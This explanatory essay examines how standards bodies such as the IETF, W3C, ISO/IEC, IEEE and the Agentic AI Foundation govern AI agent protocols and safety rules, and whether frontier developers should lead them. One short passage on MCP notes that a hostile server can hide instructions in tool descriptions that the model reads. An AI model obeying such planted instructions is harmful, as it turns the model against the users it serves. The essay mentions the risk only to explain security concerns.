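# Including or excluding frontier AI developers in consensus-based standards bodies

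## How standards bodies reach consensus, and where AI agent standards are written

A technical standard is a published specification that independent parties can follow so that their products work together or reach a known level of quality or safety. For example, standards let a phone from one maker join a wireless network from another. Many standards come from consensus standards bodies, which adopt specifications by general agreement under published rules, hear objections, and give people who disagree a right of appeal.

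This way of working becomes harder when one participant is much more powerful than the others, or when the others do not trust it. Standards bodies have had this problem with browser makers, companies that wanted copy protection on the web, and intelligence agencies. They now have it with frontier AI developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies also write many of the protocols for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by calling tools and services on someone's behalf.

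Some people would let frontier AI developers lead standards work, because they know the technology and have to implement the resulting standards. Others would give them the same standing as other participants, exclude them from decisions, or let them take part with limits. Much depends on how a given body makes decisions, which varies more than the shared word "consensus" suggests.

### Why nobody has to adopt a standard

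Companies generally have no legal obligation to follow a technical standard. A committee's standard has an effect only if implementers, the companies that would build it into their products, adopt it.

Suppose a committee specifies a way for websites to tell AI agents which pages are off limits, but the developer whose agents make 60% of agent visits declines to support it. Few site owners will add the signal, because most of the agent visits to their sites would ignore it. Smaller developers then gain little by honouring it. The large developer has defeated the standard without winning a vote or attending a meeting. A small developer that ignored the standard would mostly hurt itself, since its product would stop working with everyone else's.

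Governments can turn voluntary standards into requirements. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to base their regulations on international standards, though *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) explains that they have some freedom in which standard they choose and how they use it. In the United States, OMB's *Circular No. A-119*, a White House budget office instruction last revised in 2016, directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and purchasing instead of government-written ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A standard that a company was free to ignore can therefore become a condition of sale, which is a large part of why governments care who wrote it.

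### Who takes part and who decides

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, where the group makes its final decisions, and participants speak for themselves, not for their employers. Because it has no membership to define who could vote, the IETF decides by rough consensus instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how this should work.

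The chair of a working group assesses consensus by considering the technical objections, not by counting supporters. The group must either change the design to meet an objection or explain why the problem does not justify a change. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector remains unhappy, and the objector can appeal. An unanswered objection blocks the document, however many people support it. In Resnick's example, a hundred people want to publish a protocol and five oppose it because it could congest the network, and there is no consensus if nobody answers the five.

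Resnick then considers the reverse case, in which an engineer whose favourite algorithm has lost the argument recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, to post messages supporting it. The chair asks whether they have new information, gets no reply, and may still find rough consensus for the original design. Deals do not count as consensus either. If two factions agree to stop criticising each other's proposals, the problems in both remain unsolved. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an idea, but only to find out where the discussion should start.

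The outcome depends heavily on the chair's judgement. Resnick wrote the document because working groups had drifted towards majority voting, and he conceded that an appeals body would find the case of the hundred recruits incredibly hard to sort out. The recruits' ignorance makes them easier to discount, and Resnick acknowledged that a company sending people who know the technology would be much harder to discount.

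The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology, is a membership organisation made up mostly of companies, universities and other institutions that pay an annual fee. These members have a say in which topics W3C works on. As W3C (2023) described the procedure, staff and members draft a charter for a new working group, the members review it, and the group starts only if there is support for putting resources into the topic. W3C (2025) kept that review in the process that took effect on 18 August 2025, and added a refinement phase before it so that people could settle small disputes over a charter early.

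W3C groups also aim for consensus. Anyone a group cannot satisfy may file a Formal Objection, and if it cannot be resolved, W3C convenes a Council, a small committee that makes the final decision to overrule or uphold it. The Council draws mainly on two standing committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. In W3C's index of rulings, one Council overruled an objection to a digital credentials specification that relied on part of an ISO/IEC standard, and another upheld an objection to declaring the device vibration specification obsolete.

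The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share rules under which each country votes through one national standards body. Under these rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a committee's chair first judges whether its participating members, the national bodies that have signed up to do the work, have reached consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned, and sustained opposition is not a veto.

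All the national bodies then vote on the draft, normally twice. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If 30 participating members and 20 other countries vote, 13 votes against will stop the draft wherever they come from, since 13 of 50 is 26%. Eleven are enough if they all come from participating members, because that leaves only 19 of the 30 in favour, one short of two-thirds. A group of votes large enough to stop a proposal is called a blocking share.

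No company has a vote in this process. A frontier developer can try to persuade the national body in its home country, or have a national body or a recognised partner organisation appoint its staff to a working group as experts. Experts from national bodies act in a personal capacity, which formally separates them from the country that sent them but does little to limit their employers' influence. ISO and IEC also have a quicker route, in which a committee can take a document that an outside organisation has already published and issue it as a Publicly Available Specification if a simple majority of the participating members voting approve. This route would appeal to a company that wants an international label for its popular protocol.

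The IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, has the highest threshold of the bodies that vote. A working group drafts the text, and a separate group then votes on it. The *Standards Board Operations Manual* of IEEE SA, the association's standards arm, requires at least 75% of that balloting group to return a ballot and 75% of those voting yes or no to vote yes. No single category of interest, such as producers or users, may fill more than a third of the group. A no vote counts against the draft only if the voter attaches comments, which the drafters must try to resolve.

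These thresholds are easier to meet than they sound. Suppose 75 members of a 100-person balloting group return ballots and 22 of them abstain, just under the 30% abstention rate that would void the ballot. Of the remaining 53 voters, 40 are enough to approve the standard and 14 are enough to block it.

Some IEEE projects use entity voting, which gives each organisation one vote however many people it sends. An entity's representative must declare that the entity is not knowingly paying for anyone else's participation to sway the result. Individual participants must disclose their employers and other affiliations, as well as the company that controls the employer where ownership could matter.

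The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source software and, increasingly, the specifications that go with it. Its larger projects usually separate technical control from financial control. Maintainers, who earn the right to approve changes by contributing, decide what goes into the code or the specification. A governing board controls the budget and often the legal and marketing work, and companies get seats on it by paying for membership. Appeals, voting thresholds and limits on any one company's share differ from charter to charter. A board seat alone does not let a company rewrite the specification, but a company that employs maintainers can have a great deal of influence even without a seat.

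### Tests of a fair process

Because procedures differ this much, governments needed a way to tell which bodies deserve deference. In November 2000, the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed six principles for international standards, which appear in full in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017). Transparency means publishing proposals early enough for outsiders to comment in writing. Openness means membership without discrimination, at every stage from proposing work to adopting the result. Impartiality and consensus mean that the process must not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and must try to reconcile conflicting arguments. Effectiveness and relevance mean that a standard should meet real regulatory and market needs without harming fair competition or stifling innovation. Coherence requires bodies to avoid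 duplicating each other's work, and the development dimension requires them to help poorer countries take part in practice.

OMB's circular has five criteria: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Balance, the criterion that bears most directly on powerful companies, means that many kinds of party have a real part in the work and no one interest dominates the decisions. The WTO principles have no equivalent rule for categories of participant and no express right of appeal, partly because trade negotiators were worried about countries shutting one another out. Under those principles, openness means being open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member, so a process could qualify even if the same three companies supplied the experts for every delegation.

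Each of the five bodies fits the American list differently. The IETF has an appeals process and is unusually open, but it has no interest categories to balance. It relies on its working groups to recruit implementers and outside experts for a wider range of views. Industry consortia often have trouble meeting several of the criteria at once, and selling board seats is hard to reconcile with balance. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, or using one would be impractical, the circular lets agencies use other standards, which can include those from consortia and those in wide commercial use. A protocol that one company wrote and everybody adopted could qualify.

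Political scientists distinguish between input and output legitimacy, terms Fritz Scharpf developed in work on the European Union. A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because of who took part and how, and output legitimacy when they accept it because it works well. Most of the WTO principles and all five of OMB's criteria concern input legitimacy. Only the WTO principles of effectiveness and coherence are mainly about output.

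A committee can give everyone a fair hearing and still publish a standard nobody uses, and four engineers at one company may write a protocol so useful that few people ask who took part. Supporters of open process often reply that good input produces good output. Resnick argues that, for the IETF, consensus is a means to the best technical result, and that majority voting leads to worse engineering because it overrides the objections of minorities who happen to be right. That is plausible for a congestion bug, which a lone expert can demonstrate, but less obviously true of questions such as how much freedom an agent should have, where people disagree about what a good result would be.

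### What agent standards cover, and who writes them

An agent standard is a published specification of how AI agents connect to tools, websites or each other, or of how safely they must behave. There are three kinds, and developers' incentives differ for each.

Among AI agent standards, connection protocols are the most advanced. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to link AI applications to outside tools and data. If someone asks an assistant to book a meeting room, for example, the assistant's software contacts an MCP server, a program run by the owner of the booking system. The software fetches a list of available actions, with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and passes it to the model. The model picks an action and fills in the inputs, and the software sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Without a shared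 protocol, connecting ten assistants to a hundred services could take a thousand separate connectors. With one, it takes 110 implementations, because each assistant and each service implements the protocol once.

This convenience creates a security risk, even in a protocol that only connects systems. The model reads the descriptions as part of its input, so the owner of a hostile server can hide instructions in them.

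Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, does a similar job between agents. An agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a file that lists the agent's skills, address and login method. A second agent can use the card to send the first a task, follow its progress, answer requests for more information, and collect the finished work. Neither operator has to reveal the model, memory or tools behind its agent. For example, one company's AI travel agent could hand a visa question to another company's specialist agent.

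Both protocols now live at the Linux Foundation, MCP under its Agentic AI Foundation, which has a board of paying members. There are many similar projects. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists, among others, two different protocols abbreviated ACP (there is also a third), an agent discovery project that began at Cisco, and Agentic Resource Discovery, a specification written in the summer of 2026 by people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. Branscombe points out that control over how agents find services brings influence over which services they find. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her the situation was a "land grab".

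Older standards bodies have also begun to take up agent protocols. W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group aims to develop protocols that let agents discover, identify and work with one another across the web, and invites AI companies, browser makers, academics and regulators to join. W3C community groups are open to non-members, but the specifications they publish are not W3C standards. IETF participants discussed agent protocols in a session in July 2026.

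The second kind covers signals between agents and the sites they visit, and the IETF leads this work. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes two of its working groups. One of them, AI Preferences, is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, such as whether a developer may train models on it. Publishers would attach the statement through HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, or through robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The group does not try to enforce these preferences, determine whether anyone has respected them, or authenticate crawlers.

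The Web Bot Auth group is working on a way to authenticate bots with cryptographic signatures. A bot's operator signs its requests with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which a site can use to check that a visitor claiming to be a given company's crawler really is. Together, the two groups' work would let a site owner state a preference and recognise who ignored it, but developers would still decide whether to comply. Developers have much less reason of their own to adopt a preference signal than a connecting protocol, because the signal mostly restricts their product while the protocol makes it more useful.

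Flanagan found less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. The long-established bodies have mostly picked separate problems, while the land grab is among the connecting protocols that companies created, which compete with each other.

Safety requirements, the third kind, are the least developed for agents. An example would be a rule that an agent must get a person's approval before it makes a payment or deletes records, together with a test for whether it does. The closest existing standard is the more general ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages the AI systems it builds or uses, and an agent developer can follow it without placing any particular limit on what the agent does. In Europe, a joint committee of the regional standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is responsible for writing standards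 to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. This gives developers more reason to care about its wording than they would have with a purely voluntary standard.

The United States has so far taken a lighter approach. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the federal standards agency, launched a programme on AI agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The programme covers research on agent security and identity, support for open-source protocols, and the promotion of "industry-led development of agent standards". NIST plans to issue its own guidelines but presents itself as a facilitator of standards, and the industry it expects to lead includes the companies whose agents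 the standards would constrain.

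## The case for letting AI developers lead

People who want AI developers to lead see nothing wrong with NIST's arrangement. They argue that the companies that build and run agents encounter problems first and can fix them fastest, and that these companies have the users a standard needs to have any effect. They also argue that outsiders lose nothing because anyone interested may join.

Representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made this case on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. They shared a panel with a White House adviser and the acting director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that runs the agent programme. The transcript in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows hardly any disagreement among them.

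### What the builders know

Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said that before Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a business had to build each link between a model and its data by hand, and a business that had done this for one vendor's model was "kind of stuck" with that vendor. MCP, which Sellitto was promoting, makes it easier for customers to leave Anthropic. Developers rely largely on cases like this to argue that their interests match everyone else's.

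Some of the relevant knowledge is hard to get without running agents. When a developer connects an app to an online calendar, it usually registers the app with the calendar service first, so the service can identify it. An AI assistant may connect to an MCP server for the first time while its user is waiting, when neither has any record of the other. Paul Carleton, an Anthropic engineer and one of MCP's core maintainers, explained at a conference in October 2025 that attackers can exploit this to trick people into granting access. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes the talk and lists the maintainers' proposed fixes. One of them, SEP-991, would have the assistant's software identify itself with a web address where the server can look up who made it. A committee with no members who ran such connections would probably have found the problem later.

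The officials on the panel agreed that government knows less. CAISI's acting director said that Washington sees only "a small slice of what's going on in industry", and offered the tail lights of cars as a model. In this telling, NIST did not pick the shade of red. It brought manufacturers together, and they agreed on one with help from NIST's experts. (American vehicle safety rules do now require red tail lights, so the story is about who writes a rule, not about doing without one.)

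White House adviser Sihao Huang preferred the example of the internet, whose open protocols beat the closed networks that companies and countries tried to build. But Huang also credited the US government with funding those protocols, which makes them a poor precedent for industry leadership. SSL, the encryption layer that made online shopping safe, is a better precedent. Netscape, a browser company, wrote it in the mid-1990s, but led the work for only a few years before the IETF took over and published the successor.

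OpenAI's Michael Brown said that industries "certainly still need to be front and center" because they are the practitioners. He was talking about the sectors that will use agents, such as carmakers, rather than AI companies, and he left the role of the research labs to be worked out. Hospitals know things about patient records that OpenAI does not, so if expertise justifies a leading role, hospitals should have one too, at least for agents that handle patient records. CAISI did plan sessions with education, healthcare and finance, but its acting director said the main question for them would be why they were not adopting agents.

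### Speed and adoption

MCP went from release to more than 10,000 published servers in about a year. By then ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's own Claude supported it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which now houses the protocol. An ISO standard usually takes around three years to develop. Brown told the panel that MCP, which was widely adopted before any committee had voted on it, is now "just like the thing".

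Developers do not always converge like this. They arrived at one common standard for connecting models to tools because Anthropic moved early and its rivals chose to follow. Google and OpenAI, however, each wrote a protocol for agents that shop on a user's behalf at about the same time, and merchants may have to support both. Brown did not know whether the two protocols compete or complement each other.

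NIST is betting that industry will mostly converge on standards, with some help. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, dated 17 February 2026, warns of a "fragmented ecosystem" if agents cannot work together. The public could comment on agent security until 9 March and on agent identity until 2 April. The announcement also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as a goal. Three days later, the panel assured builders in India and Kenya that American companies would buy what they built. The goal and the assurance can be compatible, but the WTO's principle of impartiality would count against a standards process designed to favour one country's suppliers.

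### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP. Block, the payments company behind Square, contributed goose, an agent that runs on the user's computer. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for telling coding agents how a software project works. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Block approached the Linux Foundation after releasing goose in January 2025, that Anthropic wanted a similar home for MCP, and that the two companies thought one foundation would be stronger than two. OpenAI joined soon afterwards.

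Membership has four tiers. The fees below, from Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies pay between $5,000 and $20,000 more. The member counts are as of 24 February 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members, for a total of 146.

| Tier | Fee | Members | Seats and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8, the maximum | A guaranteed board seat each, and full votes on governance and policy |
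| Gold | $200,000 | 36 | One board seat between them, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | 102 | Places in working groups, and the right to nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | None in the total | No vote and no board seat |

The eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only three of them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are frontier developers. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so the frontier developers are less outnumbered than they look, but Bloomberg and Block are mainly users of AI models, and Cloudflare runs infrastructure for websites.

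At list prices, the 36 Gold members pay $7.2 million in total and the Platinum members pay $2.8 million. The Gold members share one seat, which went to Shopify in January 2026. Other companies cannot buy a guaranteed seat because the Platinum tier is full.

Joining at the lower levels is easy, though, and the membership is broad. It includes Huawei, the French model developer Mistral AI, JPMorgan Chase, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute joined at the Silver tier, which, unlike associate membership, lets it nominate people for committees. Neither Meta nor xAI appeared in the December or February lists.

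The board sets the foundation's budget, strategy and policies. It appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each platinum member, to set the requirements for new projects and review applications. The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch. The board also set up seven working groups on subjects such as security, agent payments, and identity and trust. Any member may take part, but the groups only make proposals to the board and the technical committee. The chair of the board, David Nalley, is from Amazon Web Services.

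Control over entry could matter a good deal in a field with so many rival protocols. If the foundation takes in one protocol for agent discovery and turns down another, the accepted protocol gets the foundation's name, events and staff, and developers will tend to assume it is the safe choice. The eight companies whose representatives decide may have a protocol of their own under consideration.

### How MCP changes

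None of this gives the board control over what goes into MCP. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally" and that each project's maintainers and steering committees make the technical decisions.

A good example is the change they made to MCP's connections. Until July 2026, an assistant's software opened a connection with a set-up message, which settled the version of MCP and the features that it and the server would use. The server could then issue a session number, which the assistant's software had to attach to every later request. This caused problems for services that ran on many machines, because a later request might reach a machine that didn't recognise the session number, and the request would fail. To prevent this, an operator had to synchronise session data across the machines or send each user back to the same one.

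The specification of 28 July 2026 removed these sessions. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that each request now carries its own version and feature information, so any machine can answer it. The same release moved optional capabilities into separately versioned extensions, which keeps the core of the protocol small. Engineers at companies with heavy traffic would have faced the old problem every day, which supports the argument that the people who run a technology know best what to fix. The change also shows whose problems get noticed, since someone with a small server on a single machine gains much less and still has to update it to follow the new version.

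The history of MCP Apps, the first official extension to the protocol, is better documented. The extension lets a tool return a form or dashboard that appears inside the conversation, so a user can pick seats from a theatre plan instead of reading a list. OpenAI already had a kit for building such apps, and the community project MCP-UI had been working on the same idea. OpenAI and Anthropic combined the two and launched the result on 26 January 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code then shipped it.

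Nalley says the foundation's neutral governance made this collaboration possible. But the foundation was only seven weeks old when the extension launched, so some of the joint work probably began before the foundation existed. The developers' argument about adoption is stronger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Block and Microsoft, all platinum members of the foundation, make the four products that shipped the extension. A standard that launches with support in ChatGPT and Claude already has the adoption that most standards fail to get.

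Since maintainers make the technical decisions, their employers matter more than the names on the board. One maintainer, Carleton, works for Anthropic. The foundation's membership lists sort companies by tier, so they do not show how many other maintainers do. If five of nine maintainers worked for Anthropic, the company would have a majority on technical decisions while holding only one of nine board seats, without breaking any rule. The Linux Foundation's assurance about single members is hard to judge without knowing how many maintainers work for Anthropic. IEEE, by contrast, requires individual participants to disclose their affiliations.

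### Paid seats and the freedom to fork

The obvious criticism of the Agentic AI Foundation is that it sells influence. On its membership page, it offers platinum members "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", and an organisation that cannot pay gets no vote. Defenders reply that the code is open, that projects govern themselves, and that anyone who dislikes a decision can copy the project and develop the copy separately.

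The projects' independence partly answers the complaint, since a platinum member's $350,000 does not buy a say in MCP's text. But a large company can pay engineers to work on the protocol full-time until some become maintainers, which most small organisations cannot afford.

The freedom to fork is very useful for software that people can use alone. A programmer who dislikes a change to goose can keep running the old version without anyone's permission. But a protocol is useful only when the other side also supports it. If a group of hospitals wanted MCP to require a person's approval before any tool could change a patient's record, they could quickly copy the specification and add the rule. However, ChatGPT and Claude would not support their version unless OpenAI and Anthropic chose to, and the hospitals could probably not call it MCP because the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks.

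Microsoft or Google might succeed in forking MCP because each has widely used products in which to ship the result. The browser makers did something similar when they set up their own group, WHATWG, to develop HTML outside W3C. The threat of a fork by such large rivals probably stops Anthropic from running MCP purely for its own benefit, but it mainly protects the platinum members from one another. It also gives the hospitals some protection, but only where one of those rivals wants the same thing they do.

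Letting developers lead is defensible for protocols that connect systems, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The largest companies all want MCP to work, they lose customers if it has bugs, and bad decisions are usually visible and reversible.

### Writing the safety rules

The same companies also want a leading role in setting safety standards, which would restrict their products. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its website lists "support standards development" as part of its mandate, alongside research and information sharing.

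Judging by its *Publications*, the Frontier Model Forum works on standards in two ways. It documents industry practice, with a report on third-party assessments in August 2025 and a brief on security for AI agents in June 2026. It also submits comments to government agencies. It commented on NIST's outline of a standard for testing AI systems and later answered CAISI's request for information on agent security. Its latest step is a technical committee, dating from 4 December 2026, that is meant to help carry out the commitments six companies have made to the White House.

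Those commitments come from the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The dates are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

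The arrangement has supporters outside the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a more permanent arrangement. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). It would vet the most capable models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that within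 a week the Trump administration was considering its own independent regulator along these lines, with industry input.

The government's version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month the press reported that the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would operate without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

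The authority's rules would cover how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and who may act as an outside auditor. According to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the authority would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. Its planners were reportedly discussing whether it should test models itself, as CAISI does now. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. These details are second-hand, and nobody had yet set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

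FINRA's enforcement powers are much clearer. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. A body with voluntary membership and no agency above it would have FINRA's structure but lack the powers that make brokers obey. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele concluded from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The developers can fairly answer that they asked for federal oversight first and did not get it. A weak body may be better than none, provided that it does not become the reason for never creating a strong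 one.

The promise that outsiders may join is also less secure here than in the Agentic AI Foundation. In August 2026 the White House met with the large developers about a new voluntary framework for frontier models and kept the text private, which annoyed smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

Forking a standard, or publishing a rival version, does not help with safety rules. If the authority set a lax test for agents that can make payments, an unhappy consumer group could publish a stricter one, but developers could ignore it. The people harmed by a lax rule are often not customers of the company that followed it, so they cannot switch to a competitor.

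The conflict is clearest in the choice of auditors. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, welcomed the companies' calls for outside evaluators and set conditions for making them credible. Under these conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with those organisations, or pay them according to what they find. An authority that certified independent auditors but did not test models itself could meet these conditions, although its founders would have a say in who counted as qualified. An authority that did its own testing would fail the condition on governance unless Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up control of it.

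## The case for open participation on equal terms

At the IETF, companies have no formal control to give up. Anyone may take part as an individual, including the staff of AI developers and intelligence agencies. An engineer from OpenAI has the same formal standing as a student with a good argument. Supporters of this arrangement think it makes special rules for frontier developers unnecessary. If the chair of a working group weighs arguments instead of counting supporters, a big company gains little from its size, and the group gets the company's expertise without letting it decide the outcome.

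The IETF acknowledges that employers have influence. *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), the slides for a July 2026 IETF session on agents, tells people to give their affiliation when they speak. Participants who know that their employer holds a patent on a contribution must disclose it or stay out of the discussion. The IETF also caps the number of people from one employer on the committee that chooses its leaders, but it has no such cap in working groups, where a company can send any number of people.

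### Why fifty people should count for no more than two

Resnick's test for rough consensus depends only on whether the group has left a technical objection unanswered, so five people can prevail over a hundred, whether they are for a proposal or against it.

Resnick also wants chairs to ask who cannot live with a design, and to put less weight on who prefers it. A preference for another design does not hold up the work, whether it comes from one person or a whole department.

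Suppose a group is writing a rule on when an AI agent must ask its user before paying for something, and a developer proposes that payments of up to $50 need no approval. Sixty of the developer's engineers write to the mailing list in support. Then someone from a small bank points out that a dishonest shop could split a $5,000 charge into a hundred payments of $50. However many engineers support the proposal, the group must now change the rule, perhaps by adding a daily limit, or explain why the bank's worry is misplaced. Each extra employee would have helped the developer in a vote, but in a consensus process they help only if they offer new reasons.

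Sixty engineers can do more than send messages of support, however. They can write the first draft, so that everyone else has to argue against their text. They can answer each objection the same afternoon and test the rival design for faults. This work is legitimate, and much of it is useful. Under Resnick's test, repeated messages count for little, but this work still helps a company's case, and a large company can pay for more of it.

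The test also works only for objections that can be checked technically. If a consumer group told the same committee that $50 was too much for software to spend without asking, it would have no bug to demonstrate. The chair could treat the complaint as a preference and move on, or as an objection the committee had to answer. Either choice would be hard to defend on technical grounds, and the developer's engineers would probably argue that the complaint was a preference.

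### The proposal for an agent protocol group

The IETF's work on agent protocols grew out of informal gatherings. *AI Protocols* (Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists two side meetings, in Madrid and Montreal. The Montreal meeting drew 125 people in person and about as many online. One of its organisers later made the case for the IETF on its blog, arguing that work drawing on many people's views usually ends up with far greater reach and adoption than a single vendor's work (*Agentic AI communications*, 2026). That may hold for most internet protocols, but MCP, which a single vendor wrote, had already spread widely by then.

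In March 2026 the IETF held a session in Shenzhen which, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026), was meant to summarise the efforts under way, including those at W3C and the Linux Foundation, and to identify what the IETF could take on. The request to form a working group went before a meeting in Vienna on 23 July.

Nine people made that request, which Krishnan edited (*Agent Communication Protocols*, 2026). Three of them worked for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. The ninth, Jonathan Rosenberg, listed no employer. Alibaba was the only frontier developer among the employers. The others mostly make or run networks, and the group proposed a new layer in the network.

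The presenters used a business trip to explain the need for a session protocol. A user asks an agent to book the trip, and the agent passes the work to other agents, some of them at other companies. The user then says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right agent and stop the right task while the flight booking, and perhaps a voice call with the user, carry on. HTTP cannot do this because it treats each request as separate and does not keep track of a session. WebSocket keeps a connection open in both directions, but it cannot shut down one part of the conversation and leave the rest running. The presenters wanted a session protocol that would handle this beneath MCP, Google's A2A and any other agent protocol, so that each would not need its own method.

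In January 2026, Dave Raggett of W3C told colleagues that the draft charter anticipated using existing protocols such as A2A as the baseline for an IETF protocol between agents. But the charter text presented in July did not include such a protocol among its main products. The presenters drew MCP and A2A in a layer above the new one and marked that layer out of scope. The chairs wrote in their slides that the IETF could refer to the Linux Foundation's work on A2A and MCP and coordinate with it, but "we cannot direct it".

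### What the room thought

The chairs ended the session with eight shows of hands, which people cast online. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results. (Co-chair Orie Steele compiled these draft minutes with Anthropic's Claude, working from the note-takers' record, the chat and the slides, and the names of speakers are provisional.)

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
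|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place for the work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
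| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People rejected the scope by more than three to one, then supported forming a group by three to one. Only 56 people opposed the group or had no opinion on it, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 68 of the 124 who rejected the scope still wanted a group. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, thought that some had taken "is it correct" to mean "is it complete".

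The polls did not settle the matter, and the IETF did not charter a group that day. The chairs took the results to the mailing list and reopened the question of scope there. This fits the view of Resnick, who prefers humming partly because a show of hands can make it look as though the numbers matter. By his test, a chair can conclude very little from a 154 to 51 result until someone finds out what concerned the 51.

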